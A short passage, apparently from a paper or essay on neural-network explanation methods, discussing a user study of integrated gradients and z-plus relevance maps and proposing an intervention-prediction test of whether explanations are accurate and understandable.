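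The user study also shows that an explanation can be exact without being useful to people. Integrated gradients divide the output exactly among the pixels, yet participants learned almost nothing about the border from them. A map can also lead people to the right answer while being wrong about the channels. A blurry map that marks the border would have helped participants even if z-plus had mixed up the relevance of several channels while passing it down through the network, as the tests with random relevance suggest it can.

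One could test whether an explanation is both accurate and understandable by asking people to predict the effect of an intervention. Participants would see an explanation and predict how the output will change when a particular channel is set to zero. Researchers would then compare these predictions with the measured result. Participants would tend to answer wrongly if the explanation misstated the computation, even persuasively, or if they couldn't understand it.
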